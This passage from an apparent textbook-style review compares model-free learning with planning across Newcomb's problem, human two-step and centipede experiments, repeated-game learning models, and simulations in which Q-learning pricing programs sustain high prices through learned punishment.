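In Newcomb's problem, REINFORCE's average update moves the policy in the wrong direction. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5q, which rises with q at a rate of 5. But the update depends on the reward for one-boxing minus the reward for two-boxing under the current policy, which is 10q − (5 + 10q) = −5. The difference of 10 is the effect of q on what the predictor puts in the box, which REINFORCE omits because its gradient covers only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. It therefore learns to take both boxes, as a value-based learner does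 when it settles. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work, but the calculation is simple in this example.

A learner could capture the missing effect by trying slightly different policies, using each for long enough that the predictor responds, and comparing their total rewards. This would lead it to take one box, but it would need much more experience for each change. Bell and colleagues mention another option, training a network to predict expected reward from a description of the whole policy, but leave open how practical it would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also argues for evaluating policies more directly. Its agent decides using a cautious lower estimate of expected reward, and the implementation covers only simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems with finitely many outcomes.

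## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can set payoffs so that two decision rules lead to opposite actions, then see which action people take. Psychologists have mostly done this with one person learning a changing task, and economists with several people playing a game for money.

### The two-step task

The maze test with the devalued box distinguishes an animal that plans from one that uses stored values, but it works only once per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats a similar test many times.

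Each trial starts with a choice between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to one coloured screen, say pink, and B to another, say blue. On 30% of trials the opposite happens, which is called a *rare transition*. On the second screen, the participant chooses between two more symbols, each of which pays money with a probability that drifts slowly over the session. Seventeen people did 201 trials each, with two seconds for each choice.

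A reward after a rare transition distinguishes model-free learners from planners. Suppose a participant values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, lands on blue and wins, and the win raises her value for blue to 0.6. A model-free learner who credits A with the win now values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, so she repeats A. A planner knows that B usually leads to blue. She values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so she switches to B.

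| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Rare transition, no reward | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

Daw and colleagues found that people repeated a choice more often after a reward, as a model-free learner would, but that the effect of the reward also depended on the transition, as it would for a planner. Both effects were highly significant across the group of 17 participants. The reward effect was positive in 14 of them and the planning effect in 10.

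Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that computes both sets of values and chooses by a weighted average of them. The median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the planned ones. This mixed model fitted better than either component alone. In the model-free component, A's value moved partly towards the stored value of the screen it led to, as in SARSA, and partly towards the final reward.

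Daw and colleagues scanned the participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward learning, followed a mixture of model-free and model-based values. They had expected it to follow the model-free values alone. The activity reflected model-based values more strongly in people whose choices looked more planned. This counts against the idea that the region contains a separate model-free learner.

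### Stored responses that look like planning

The test assumes that a model-free learner keeps one value for A and one for B. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated learners that keep several values for each. Their *reward-as-cue* agent treats the last trial's outcome as part of the current state, so it learns separate values for A and B in each of four situations (after a win on pink, a loss on pink, a win on blue and a loss on blue).

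This agent learns to choose A after a win on pink and B after a win on blue, and the reverse after losses. If it chose A, landed on blue and won, it switches to B, as a planner would. But it doesn't store where A and B lead, and it predicts nothing when it chooses.

Only the last trial affects this agent's choices, while a planner's values reflect many earlier trials, so researchers can tell the two apart by looking further back. Even that check can't identify a more sophisticated agent that infers from its recent wins and losses which screen is currently better, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if pink is probably better and B if blue is. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish this agent from a planner by fitting both models to its choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. A human participant usually provides about 200 trials and may combine several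 strategies.

Akam and colleagues mostly used a simplified task, with common transitions on 80% of trials, one option per screen, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped every 50 trials. They wanted planning to be more worthwhile than in the original task, where a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that chose between A and B at random. In the simplified task, the planner won on 64.9% and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

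However, the change made even the simple model-free learner, which ignores transitions, appear to take them into account. A learner with a strong preference for one symbol is usually right, and the right symbol leads more often to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. Those trials therefore tend to come when the learner already has a strong preference and would probably repeat its choice anyway. Researchers can remove this false sign of planning by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one at the time.

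Akam and colleagues doubt that their richer strategies explain most human results, because participants are usually told how the task works and do too few trials to discover its regularities. They think the strategies are more likely in animals, which may train for weeks, and in people who have practiced a lot.

### Mistaken plans that look like habits

Researchers can also mistake planning with a wrong model of the task for learning without planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated agents that always plan but misunderstand the task. One of them learns faster from common transitions (step size 0.8) than from rare ones (step size 0.2).

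If both screens start at 0.5 and this agent wins after choosing A and landing on pink, the value of pink rises to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16. If it wins after a rare transition to blue, the value of blue rises only to 0.6, which puts A behind B by 0.04. Averaged over the two cases, a win favours repeating A, and by the same arithmetic a loss favours switching. Under the standard analysis, this counts as a model-free influence, although the agent planned every choice.

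Feher da Silva and Hare then gave people a story in place of abstract symbols and probabilities. In one version, the choices were magic carpets, and the story explained why a carpet sometimes went to the wrong mountain. The other version used spaceships. Transition and reward probabilities were the same as in the original task.

| Version of the task | Participants | Median weight on planning |
|---|---|---|
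| Daw and colleagues' original | 17 | 0.39 |
| Replication by Kool and colleagues (2016) | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpets | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceships | 24 | 0.79 |

These figures come from a conference poster. The full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), concludes that people who receive detailed instructions show little or no simple model-free influence. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an informal account of the project, Feher da Silva and Hare explain that they were originally studying habits and found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither strategy predicts. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions.

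That conclusion may be too strong, because other researchers again found a mixture when they gave 59 people the magic-carpet story. Excluding participants who failed questions about the task made no real difference. Another 59 people saw each option in the same place on every trial, and rewards had a somewhat larger direct effect on their choices. This is consistent with part of the effect coming from habits tied to particular hand movements, although the weight on planning hardly changed.

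Instructions seem to matter a great deal. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) gave people a related task without explaining its structure. Participants behaved like model-free learners at first, and only a minority began to plan with experience. Planning increased strongly once the researchers explained the structure. The same person may therefore look like a model-free learner or a planner depending on what the experimenter says beforehand, and a weight of 39% is not a fixed property of human decision making.

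### What choices alone cannot identify

A sequence of choices shows which information affected behaviour, but not when the person processed it. A participant would pass the test for planning if she pictured the two screens before choosing, but also if she updated her values for A and B between trials, as a Dyna-Q agent does, and then picked the option with the higher value. Choices also don't directly show which situations she distinguishes or what she believes about the task, so the analyst has to make assumptions about both. Even a correct estimate of the weight on planning relative to habit is ambiguous, because someone who plans on some trials and follows habit on the rest can look much like someone who blends the two on every trial.

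In one brain-imaging experiment with 20 people, each path through a two-step task included pictures from a recognisable category, such as faces, tools or scenes. While choosing, people whose choices looked planned showed brain activity associated with the upcoming pictures. This supports real lookahead in that task, though the evidence is correlational. Akam and colleagues suggest a different test, in which the experimenter occasionally swaps where A and B usually lead. A planner who keeps track of the transitions can adjust easily, while a fixed rule such as "choose A when pink is better" stops working.

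### Passing in the centipede game

Economists' best-known test of backward induction is the *centipede game*, which has the same take-or-pass form as Jehiel's three-turn game. The player who takes gets the larger share of a pot that grows with every pass. McKelvey and Palfrey ran the standard experiment, published in 1992, with students who each played about ten games and never faced the same opponent twice.

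In the four-turn version, if player 1 took the larger share on the first turn, player 1 got $0.40 and player 2 got $0.10. Each pass doubled the pot and switched which player would get the larger share, so if both players always passed, player 1 got $6.40 and player 2 got $1.60. Under backward induction, player 1 would take the larger share on the first turn. This happened in 7% of 281 games. It happened in fewer than 1% of games in a six-turn version and in 15% of games in a four-turn version with payoffs four times as large.

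The next table compares the choices in the basic four-turn game with the predictions of agent QRE, in which players allow for everyone's later mistakes, including their own. The precision is 1.7 per dollar, close to the best single value for these data.

| Turn | Mover's payoff from taking | Average payoff from passing | Players who took | Agent QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $1.19 | 7% | 25% |
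| 2 | $0.80 | $1.25 | 38% | 32% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $2.18 | 65% | 68% |
| 4 | $3.20 | $1.60 | 75% | 94% |

Agent QRE correctly predicts the main pattern, that players rarely take at first and take more often as the game goes on. It fits the middle turns well but predicts too much taking on the first and last turns. McKelvey and Palfrey originally explained the passing by assuming that about one player in twenty was an altruist who always passed, which gives selfish players a reason to pass early. In 1998 they reanalysed the data and found that agent QRE could explain the behaviour without altruists.

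Backward induction was poor advice here because, given how the other students played, passing paid more on average than taking on every turn but the last. A player who stored accurate averages would therefore have passed on the first three turns without reasoning about altruism or error. But the average for turn 3 depends on a few large payoffs. About three-quarters of players who passed there got only $0.80, and the rest got $6.40. With only ten games each, many players would have seen passing on turn 3 lead only to the $0.80 payoff. This may help explain why students took earlier as they gained experience, although level-k reasoners who revised their beliefs could have done the same.

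### Simple learning rules in repeated matrix games

Roth and Erev tested their reinforcement model in the 1990s on repeated matrix games, in which both players choose at the same time. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reviews the results. One analysis covered twelve games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise. People soon moved towards the equilibrium in some games but were still far from it after 200 rounds in others. Simple learning rules reproduced the main trends in both cases.

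A model with adjustable parameters may fit old data without predicting new data, so Erev, Roth and two colleagues tried to predict play in ten randomly chosen games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. They estimated the model's two parameters beforehand, from an experiment on individual decisions. The model updates the values of both actions, giving the latest payoff a weight of 0.45 and the old value a weight of 0.55. It also makes choices noisier when a player has recently missed out on larger payoffs.

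A model's accuracy was measured by the number of pairs of people a researcher would need to watch playing a game to predict another pair's behaviour equally well. This number was 16.7 for the learning model and 1.17 for the equilibrium, so watching two pairs would give a better prediction than the equilibrium does.

In 1999, Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to three sets of experiments, estimating the parameters on part of the data and predicting the rest. The weight on payoffs from actions not taken, δ, was generally around 0.5, and the share of old attractions kept each round, φ, was between about 0.8 and 1. People therefore seem to learn from what they could have earned, but less than from what they did earn. EWA usually predicted better than pure reinforcement or pure belief learning, although belief learning did better in some games where the players' interests were directly opposed.

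Critics objected that EWA has too many free parameters. Ho, Camerer and Chong replied in 2007 with a self-tuning version. In it, δ is 1 for actions that would have done at least as well as the chosen one and 0 for the others, and φ falls when the opponent's behaviour changes. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, say that this version predicts behaviour very well in many games but can't represent strategies that depend on the opponent's earlier moves.

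### Reciprocation in repeated dilemmas

That limitation matters most in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had pairs of people play a version of this game for 300 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point, and mutual defection gave each −1. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got −10. Players did not know how many rounds there would be. They cooperated about 30% of the time in rounds 51 to 100, but more than half the time in the last 50 rounds.

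Simple reinforcement predicts instead that both players will learn to defect. If a player's partner cooperates half the time regardless of what she does, her payoff averages −4.5 when she cooperates and 4.5 when she defects, so she learns to defect, and so does her partner. To learn to cooperate, she has to connect what she does now with how her partner responds later.

Danieli tested this explanation in a master's thesis that Erev and Roth describe. Participants came in groups of four and played the same game for 300 rounds. When they stayed in fixed pairs, they cooperated 65% of the time in the last 50 rounds. When Danieli randomly re-matched the four after every round, cooperation fell to 15%. Both conditions had the same payoffs in each round, so the difference came from whether a player was likely to meet the same partner again.

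Simple reinforcement predicts people's choices well in the re-matched groups but badly in the fixed pairs. Erev and Roth conclude that rules without foresight work best when each player has little effect on what the others do next, as in choosing a route through traffic. Group size is only one factor, though. In an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, people played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and changed partners after each game. Over many games, they learned to cooperate in the early rounds and defect near the end.

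### Learning about whole strategies

One way to keep reinforcement learning as an explanation of people's choices is to assume that players attach values to rules for playing the whole repeated game, rather than to the single actions "cooperate" and "defect". Examples of such rules are always defecting, tit-for-tat, and *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. A player who does well using tit-for-tat for a while becomes more likely to use it again. She doesn't need to foresee her partner's reactions, because the payoffs already include their effects.

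In 2005, Hanaki and colleagues built a model in which players learn about strategies, rather than single actions, using only the payoffs they receive. Ioannou and Romero extended the idea to experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning. Their simulated players choose among 26 strategies that need at most two memory states, such as "cooperating" and "punishing". In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger was the most common strategy, and most of the 1,000 simulated pairs ended up cooperating. In a companion study of four games, Ioannou and Romero found that learning over strategies fitted human choices substantially better than learning over single actions.

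The better fit requires several assumptions that learning over single actions does not. The player must keep one strategy long enough to judge it. In Ioannou and Romero's model, she keeps it for a block of rounds. The block is initially about 100 rounds and gets shorter when her payoffs differ from what she expected. Crediting unused strategies is also difficult, because their payoffs depend on a partner's strategy that she can't see. A partner who has always cooperated might be using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation. The model gives more weight to partner strategies that match a longer stretch of recent play, then calculates what each of the player's alternatives would have earned against them. So the player needs an opponent model to update her values, although she uses only those values to choose.

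Hanaki and colleagues' version avoids this because it gives no credit to unused strategies. Ioannou and Romero object that people learn differently when they can see what other options would have earned, which suggests they don't simply reinforce what they chose.

The hardest assumption to justify is the list of strategies. If a modeller includes tit-for-tat because people are known to use it, the model can't explain how people came to consider it. In *A Model of Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Romero and Rosokha (2019) try to avoid choosing a list. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four results of the previous round. Even ten values for each probability would give 100,000 strategies, so their agents begin by treating all strategies alike and gradually divide the set where payoffs differ most. In simulations, the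 agents arrive at strategies close to always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which are also the main ones found in experiments with people. The modeller still chooses to make strategies depend only on the previous round.

Simulated players also seem to settle more slowly than people. In Ioannou and Romero's simulations, only about a fifth of pairs settled within 3,000 rounds, and some took more than 30,000, while Danieli's human pairs were mostly cooperating within 300. The comparison is rough, since the payoffs differed and a simulated pair had to remain stable for 2,000 rounds before it counted as settled. But people probably arrive at the laboratory already familiar with reciprocity, while the simulated players start with no preference among their strategies.

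### Sequential patterns in choice from feedback

In the simplest learning experiments, a person repeatedly chooses between two options and learns about them only from the payoffs. Even in these experiments, people depart systematically from standard learning rules.

Bad luck with a risky option can stop a learner from trying it again, as happened to the player who recorded −10 for L. Researchers call this the *hot stove effect*. Erev and Roth report that simple models predict a strong effect, but that people show a much weaker one. People seem to explore more when exploring is likely to increase their later payoffs, which suggests some foresight. When they can also see what the other option would have paid, simple models fit their choices well as long as the payoff probabilities stay the same.

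A second pattern is the *underweighting of rare events*. People tend to give unlikely outcomes too little weight when they learn about a gamble from experience, but too much when they read a description of the same kind of gamble. Erev and Roth link the underweighting to reliance on recent payoffs, and to people's habit of ignoring safety rules because they expect an accident won't happen to them.

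The weight of 0.45 on the latest payoff produces this effect. Suppose a risky option pays 1 on 95% of rounds and −25 on the rest, for an average of −0.3, while a safe option always pays 0. A greedy learner who sees both payoffs avoids the risky option for five rounds after each loss. By then the loss has so little weight in her estimate that the risky option looks better again. Since losses come only once in 20 rounds on average, she takes the worse option about 77% of the time. A learner who weighted all her past payoffs equally would eventually settle on the safe option.

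People also tend to switch after a surprise. Nevo and Erev found in 2012 that an unusually good payoff can make people less likely to repeat what they just did, whereas most learning rules would make them more likely to repeat it. An unusually bad payoff from the option they passed up can have the same effect, even though it shows that they chose well. Nevo and Erev propose that people often repeat their last choice out of inertia, and that any surprise makes them reconsider.

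The *wavy recency effect* is harder still to reconcile with standard rules, in which a payoff's effect is strongest on the next choice and then gradually fades. In 2017, Plonsky and Erev analysed what people did in a large set of experiments after a risky option produced a rare gain. People chose that option fairly often on the next trial and least often on the one after that. They then chose it more and more often for about 15 trials before the rate fell again. Rare losses produced a similar wave, but only when people could see the payoffs of both options.

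No single step size can produce this rise and fall. Plonsky and Erev attribute it to people looking for patterns in the sequence of payoffs. Someone who has just seen a jackpot recalls that ordinary results usually followed earlier jackpots, and so avoids the risky option for a while. After several ordinary results, the situation resembles those before earlier jackpots, and the option looks attractive again. If the payoffs are independent from trial to trial, these patterns are accidental and following them gains nothing. The same habit would help in a game against an opponent who reacts to earlier moves.

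## Simulations of learning algorithms in repeated games, and market data

Simulations can show what happens when several learners using a known decision rule adapt to one another. Economists have studied this mostly with pricing, because many firms now let software set prices. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements among sellers, so if programs reached high prices by trial and error, without communicating, there would be no agreement to prosecute.

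### Two Q-learners setting prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learners compete as sellers of similar products. Both set a price at the same time in every round. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the quantity that seller 1 sells is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers' option of buying nothing. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁, and seller 2's follows in the same way. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. If they maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist would, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each.

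The learners chose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. A learner's state was the pair of prices from the previous round, which gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 action values. Each learner used the standard Q-learning update with a discount factor of 0.95, and had no information about demand or its rival's profits.

The learners used epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε = exp(−βt) after t rounds. In the main experiment, β was 0.000004 and the step size was 0.15. The learners therefore began by choosing at random, then explored 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. They visited each table entry about 20 times through random exploration alone.

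A session ended when neither learner's greedy price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions reached this point, although theory did not guarantee it. Reaching it took from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the learners explored, and a million rounds would last 114 years if prices changed every hour.

To measure how far profits rose above the competitive level, Calvano and colleagues used the *profit gain*:

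Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The profit gain is 0% at the one-round Nash equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly price. It averaged 85% over the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, and stayed between 70% and 90% across different step sizes and speeds at which exploration faded. The two sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in another 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two pairs of values. With three sellers the profit gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

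### A forced price cut

High profits don't show why the learners avoid undercutting each other. To find out, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning and forced one seller to cut its price for one round, to the level that would maximize its profit in that round. The other seller followed its table throughout, and the seller that had cut its price went back to following its own table in the next round.

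Suppose that both had settled on 1.78. The following table combines the average responses from the experiment with profits calculated from the demand formula.

| Round | Price of the seller forced to cut | Price of the other seller | Profit of the seller forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| Forced cut | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| Next round | about 1.56 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
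| After 5 to 7 more rounds, in most cases | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |

The cut raises the seller's profit by 0.032 in the first round and lowers it by about 0.075 in the second, with further losses while prices recover. Over the whole path, the average seller in this position lost 3–4% of its discounted profits. Cuts to the most profitable price failed to raise discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, and cuts of other sizes almost always failed too.

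After a small price cut, both sellers charged even less before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign of punishment, since if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point, nothing would push them further away first.

### How stored values produce a price war and a recovery

In every round of this sequence, each seller looks up the row of its table for the last pair of prices and charges the price with the highest value in that row, without predicting anything. In the row for two prices of 1.78, that price is 1.78. In the row for "I charged 1.78 and my rival charged 1.62", it is about 1.54. In rows for two low prices, it is often a somewhat higher price. The retaliation and the recovery are in different rows, and each round's prices determine which row a seller uses next.

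The values in these rows reflect later profits because of bootstrapping. If both sellers keep charging 1.78, the value of doing so approaches 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46. Now suppose that a cut leads to a single round of low prices and then a full return to 1.78. Its value is

0.355 + 0.95 × 0.248 + 0.95² × 6.46 = 6.42,

so the learner prefers not to cut. A slower recovery lowers the value of cutting further. The learner can discover this by trying cuts while it explores.

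The rival doesn't have to sacrifice profit to retaliate, either. After the first seller cuts its price, it charges about 1.56 in the next round. In that round, the rival earns 0.259 if it charges 1.54 and 0.204 if it stays at 1.78.

The learners never adopted grim trigger, and Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Under grim trigger, one seller would eventually have cut its price at random, and both would then have been stuck at low prices until they happened to explore higher prices at the same time.

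### High prices from faulty learning

A seller may also keep its price high because it hasn't learned how much a lower one would earn. Its rival could then profit by undercutting it, and no threat of punishment would be keeping prices high. Calvano and colleagues saw signs of this in an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose Q-learners chose how much to produce. Those learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, although such learners can't deter each other with threats of punishment.

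*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives a small example in which two sellers with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price. All customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

| My price | Profit if the rival charges 0.5 | Profit if the rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
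| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each seller earns more at the low price, whatever the rival charges. But suppose that both sellers have no memory, choose greedily, and currently value the low price at 0.9 and the high price at 1. Both then charge the high price of 2, and each earns 1. Because this payoff matches their estimate, neither tries the low price or learns that undercutting would have earned 1.25.

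Banchio and Mantegazza found that exploration often fails to correct the mistake. They studied memoryless epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player has $2 and may put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80.

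While both players are investing, each occasionally tries keeping the money and gets 3.8, so the value of keeping it gradually rises above that of investing. When one player switches, the other's investments start earning 1.8, and that player soon switches too. Keeping the money now earns only 2, and its value drops quickly because both players are doing it in almost every round. The value of investing barely changes, since they rarely try it. Investing soon has the higher value again, and both players go back to it at about the same time.

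Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The players explore independently, but their estimates move together, so each player's estimate for investing comes mostly from rounds when the other also invested. The same lag in updating causes Compte's Q-traps, but here it favours cooperation.

For players who start with the same values and learn in very small steps, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can persist only if the exploration rate is below

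1 − √((2 − g)/g).

With g = 1.8 this is 67%, far above the 10% or less that researchers typically use. At an exploration rate of 10%, the formulas imply that investing is the greedy choice 86% of the time for g = 1.2 and 99% of the time for g = 1.8, if the starting values lead to coupling. Players who start with other values settle on keeping the money.

### Which values each round changes

Coupling depends on the learner updating only the value of the action it took. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared this *asynchronous* updating with *synchronous* updating. In synchronous updating, the learner works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and updates all the values. The two resemble experience-weighted attraction with δ = 0 and δ = 1, respectively.

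In the basic simulation, two firms sell identical goods that cost 2 to make, customers pay up to 10, and neither firm gives any weight to future profits. Asynchronous learners settled on prices well above cost, while synchronous learners quickly reached the Nash price, which is just above 2.

Banchio and Mantegazza's two-price game shows why. When both sellers charge 2, a synchronous learner calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25 and soon switches to it. Once both have switched, it calculates that 2 would earn nothing, so the value it assigns to the high price also falls and it does not switch back. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that a learner that updates all its values at the same rate learns the dominant action, if there is one, as long as the other players keep trying all their actions.

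Asker and colleagues also let the asynchronous learners explore for twice as long as they had previously needed to settle, but this lowered prices only a little. Programming the learners to use the fact that demand falls as price rises lowered prices much more. A firm that sells half a unit at 7 can then infer that it would have sold at least half a unit at 6, for a profit of at least 2, and can raise its value for 6 if that value was below 2. With five firms, even asynchronous learners rarely settled above the competitive level.

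Synchronous learners that valued future profits also charged more than the competitive price, though considerably less than asynchronous ones. Part of this markup came from the prospect of lower profits after a price cut. But a significant part remained when the learners could not react to past prices, so that part can't have come from punishment.

Asker and colleagues consider purely asynchronous updating unrealistic, because even a shopkeeper draws conclusions about prices she hasn't charged. But a firm can calculate what other prices would have earned only if it knows enough about demand and its rivals' prices. The researchers expect real pricing software to fall between the two extremes.

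Other critics focus on how the learners explore. Abada and Lambin argue that incomplete exploration can produce results that merely look collusive, and Lambin points to simultaneous experiments as a cause. In the two-price game, a seller who tries the high price alone earns 0, but if both try it in the same round, each earns 1 and raises its estimate of that price's value. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) call such outcomes "collusion by mistake".

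Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel question whether firms would use Q-learners. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes their argument, which treats the choice of software as a separate game. If a rival's Q-learner is easy to exploit during its long training, a firm will do better with a different program, so two Q-learners may never compete with each other. Den Boer and colleagues accept that using Q-learners can still be an equilibrium if firms are patient or the algorithms learn fast enough.

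### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different results in several tests.

| Test | If punishment keeps prices high | If faulty learning keeps them high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove memory, or reduce the weight on future profits | Prices fall | Prices can stay high | Calvano and colleagues: small gains without memory, and 16% at a discount factor of 0.35 |
| Force one seller to cut its price | The rival responds and the cut loses money | The cut can be profitable | Calvano and colleagues: over 95% of cuts lose money |
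| Calculate the best reply to the rival's finished table | The seller can gain little by changing | The seller may be able to gain a lot | Calvano and colleagues: an average possible gain of 0.2% |
| Give each seller a new partner | High prices break down at first | High prices continue if sellers charge them unconditionally | Calvano and colleagues: profit gain falls from 85% to about 20% |
| Update the values of all prices | Prices can stay above the competitive level | Coupling disappears | Asker and colleagues: lower prices, but above the competitive level if the future counts |

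Most of this evidence from Calvano and colleagues' experiment supports the punishment explanation. In about half of the sessions, each seller's prices were an exact best reply to the other's table, at least in the states that play reached. The re-matched sellers also recovered high profits in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which suggests that they kept some useful knowledge but had learned to coordinate with one particular partner.

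In the first test, low prices without memory are consistent with both explanations. Removing memory makes punishment impossible, but it also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. With the same exploration schedule, the learner then visits each entry far more often and is less likely to get its value wrong.

The forced cut also doesn't show what the learners have learned. The rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. In a session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in detail, almost any unusual pair of prices led to low prices and then a gradual recovery, even if both sellers had moved together. The learned rule may be "charge a low price unless the last prices were the usual ones". Such a rule would make cuts unprofitable even though it treats a rival's cut like any other disturbance.

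### A proof for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Simulations can't show when learners are certain to find a punishment strategy. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues show how two Q-learners that remember only the previous round can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. The players share one table of values, which is called *self-play*.

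The shared-pool game with g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6 illustrates the proof. Permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and permanent cooperation is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. Suppose that the table starts with these values:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 8.5 |

Without exploration, both players start by defecting, and the stored value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 towards 5. When it drops below 6, they try cooperating. After mutual cooperation, defection still has the higher stored value, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Under this pattern, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only 6.5, so its stored value falls from 8.5 towards 6.5. Once it drops below 8, both players keep cooperating.

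The optimistic starting values are essential because the players would never have tried cooperating after mutual defection if its value had started below 5. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to players that explore, which reach a cooperative policy with high probability if the step size and exploration rate are small enough. In simulations with an exploration rate of 0.2, none of the pairs cooperated. Neural-network Q-learners that first trained against a random opponent also reached win-stay, lose-shift.

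Win-stay, lose-shift makes defection unprofitable in this example. Defecting once, with the round of mutual defection that follows, yields 3.8 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 9 = 8.24, less than the 9 from continuing to cooperate. But much of the coordination comes from self-play, because two players with the same table make the same greedy choice after any round in which both cooperated or both defected. Rival firms would normally train separate programs. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but their proof doesn't cover separate tables.

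### Faster learning with neural networks

A learner that uses a table treats the prices 1.62 and 1.66 as unrelated actions, so it has to try both. A neural network can generalise from one to the other. Frick tested whether generalising would shorten learning. The simulations used the same demand and costs as Calvano and colleagues but let the sellers choose any price in the range.

His learners used *soft actor-critic*, which trains two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor takes last round's prices and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the program draws its next price. The critic estimates action values and is needed only for training. As in the soft Bellman equation, a bonus for randomness keeps the learner exploring. To choose a price after training, the program runs the actor once and does not search through future prices.

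Frick ran 100 pairs for 50,000 rounds each, or about six years of hourly prices. The average profit gain was about 30%, well below the 85% that Calvano and colleagues' tables reached and below the 40% he gives for uniform pricing. When he forced each seller in turn to undercut its rival for one round, the cut was not profitable in 36% of cases. In those cases, prices fell for about one round and then gradually returned, as the sellers matched each other at slightly higher prices each time.

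The 36% figure is hard to interpret on its own because a price cut can be unprofitable for two reasons: rivals may punish it, or the price may already be at the one-round Nash level, where no seller can gain by cutting. Unprofitable cuts are therefore evidence of collusion only if prices are also high. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable. The profitable cuts typically raised profits by a few hundredths of a percent or less. However, Frick averaged these gains over 100 rounds, so a seller that earned 1% more in one round and was not punished would show a gain of only 0.01%.

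In the same setting, proximal policy optimisation learned fastest and earned the highest profits of the methods, reaching profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds. It charged high prices whatever the rival had done. Unlike the other methods, it did not punish undercutting, so any rival could have exploited it by charging less.

### Comparison with quantal response and best response

If each seller chose the best price for the current round, given the other's price, both would end up at about 1.47. A level-1 seller, who expects the rival to choose at random from Calvano and colleagues' grid, would charge about 1.58, and a level-2 seller would charge about 1.51. These models all fail to predict the high prices because they leave out how the rival will respond in later rounds.

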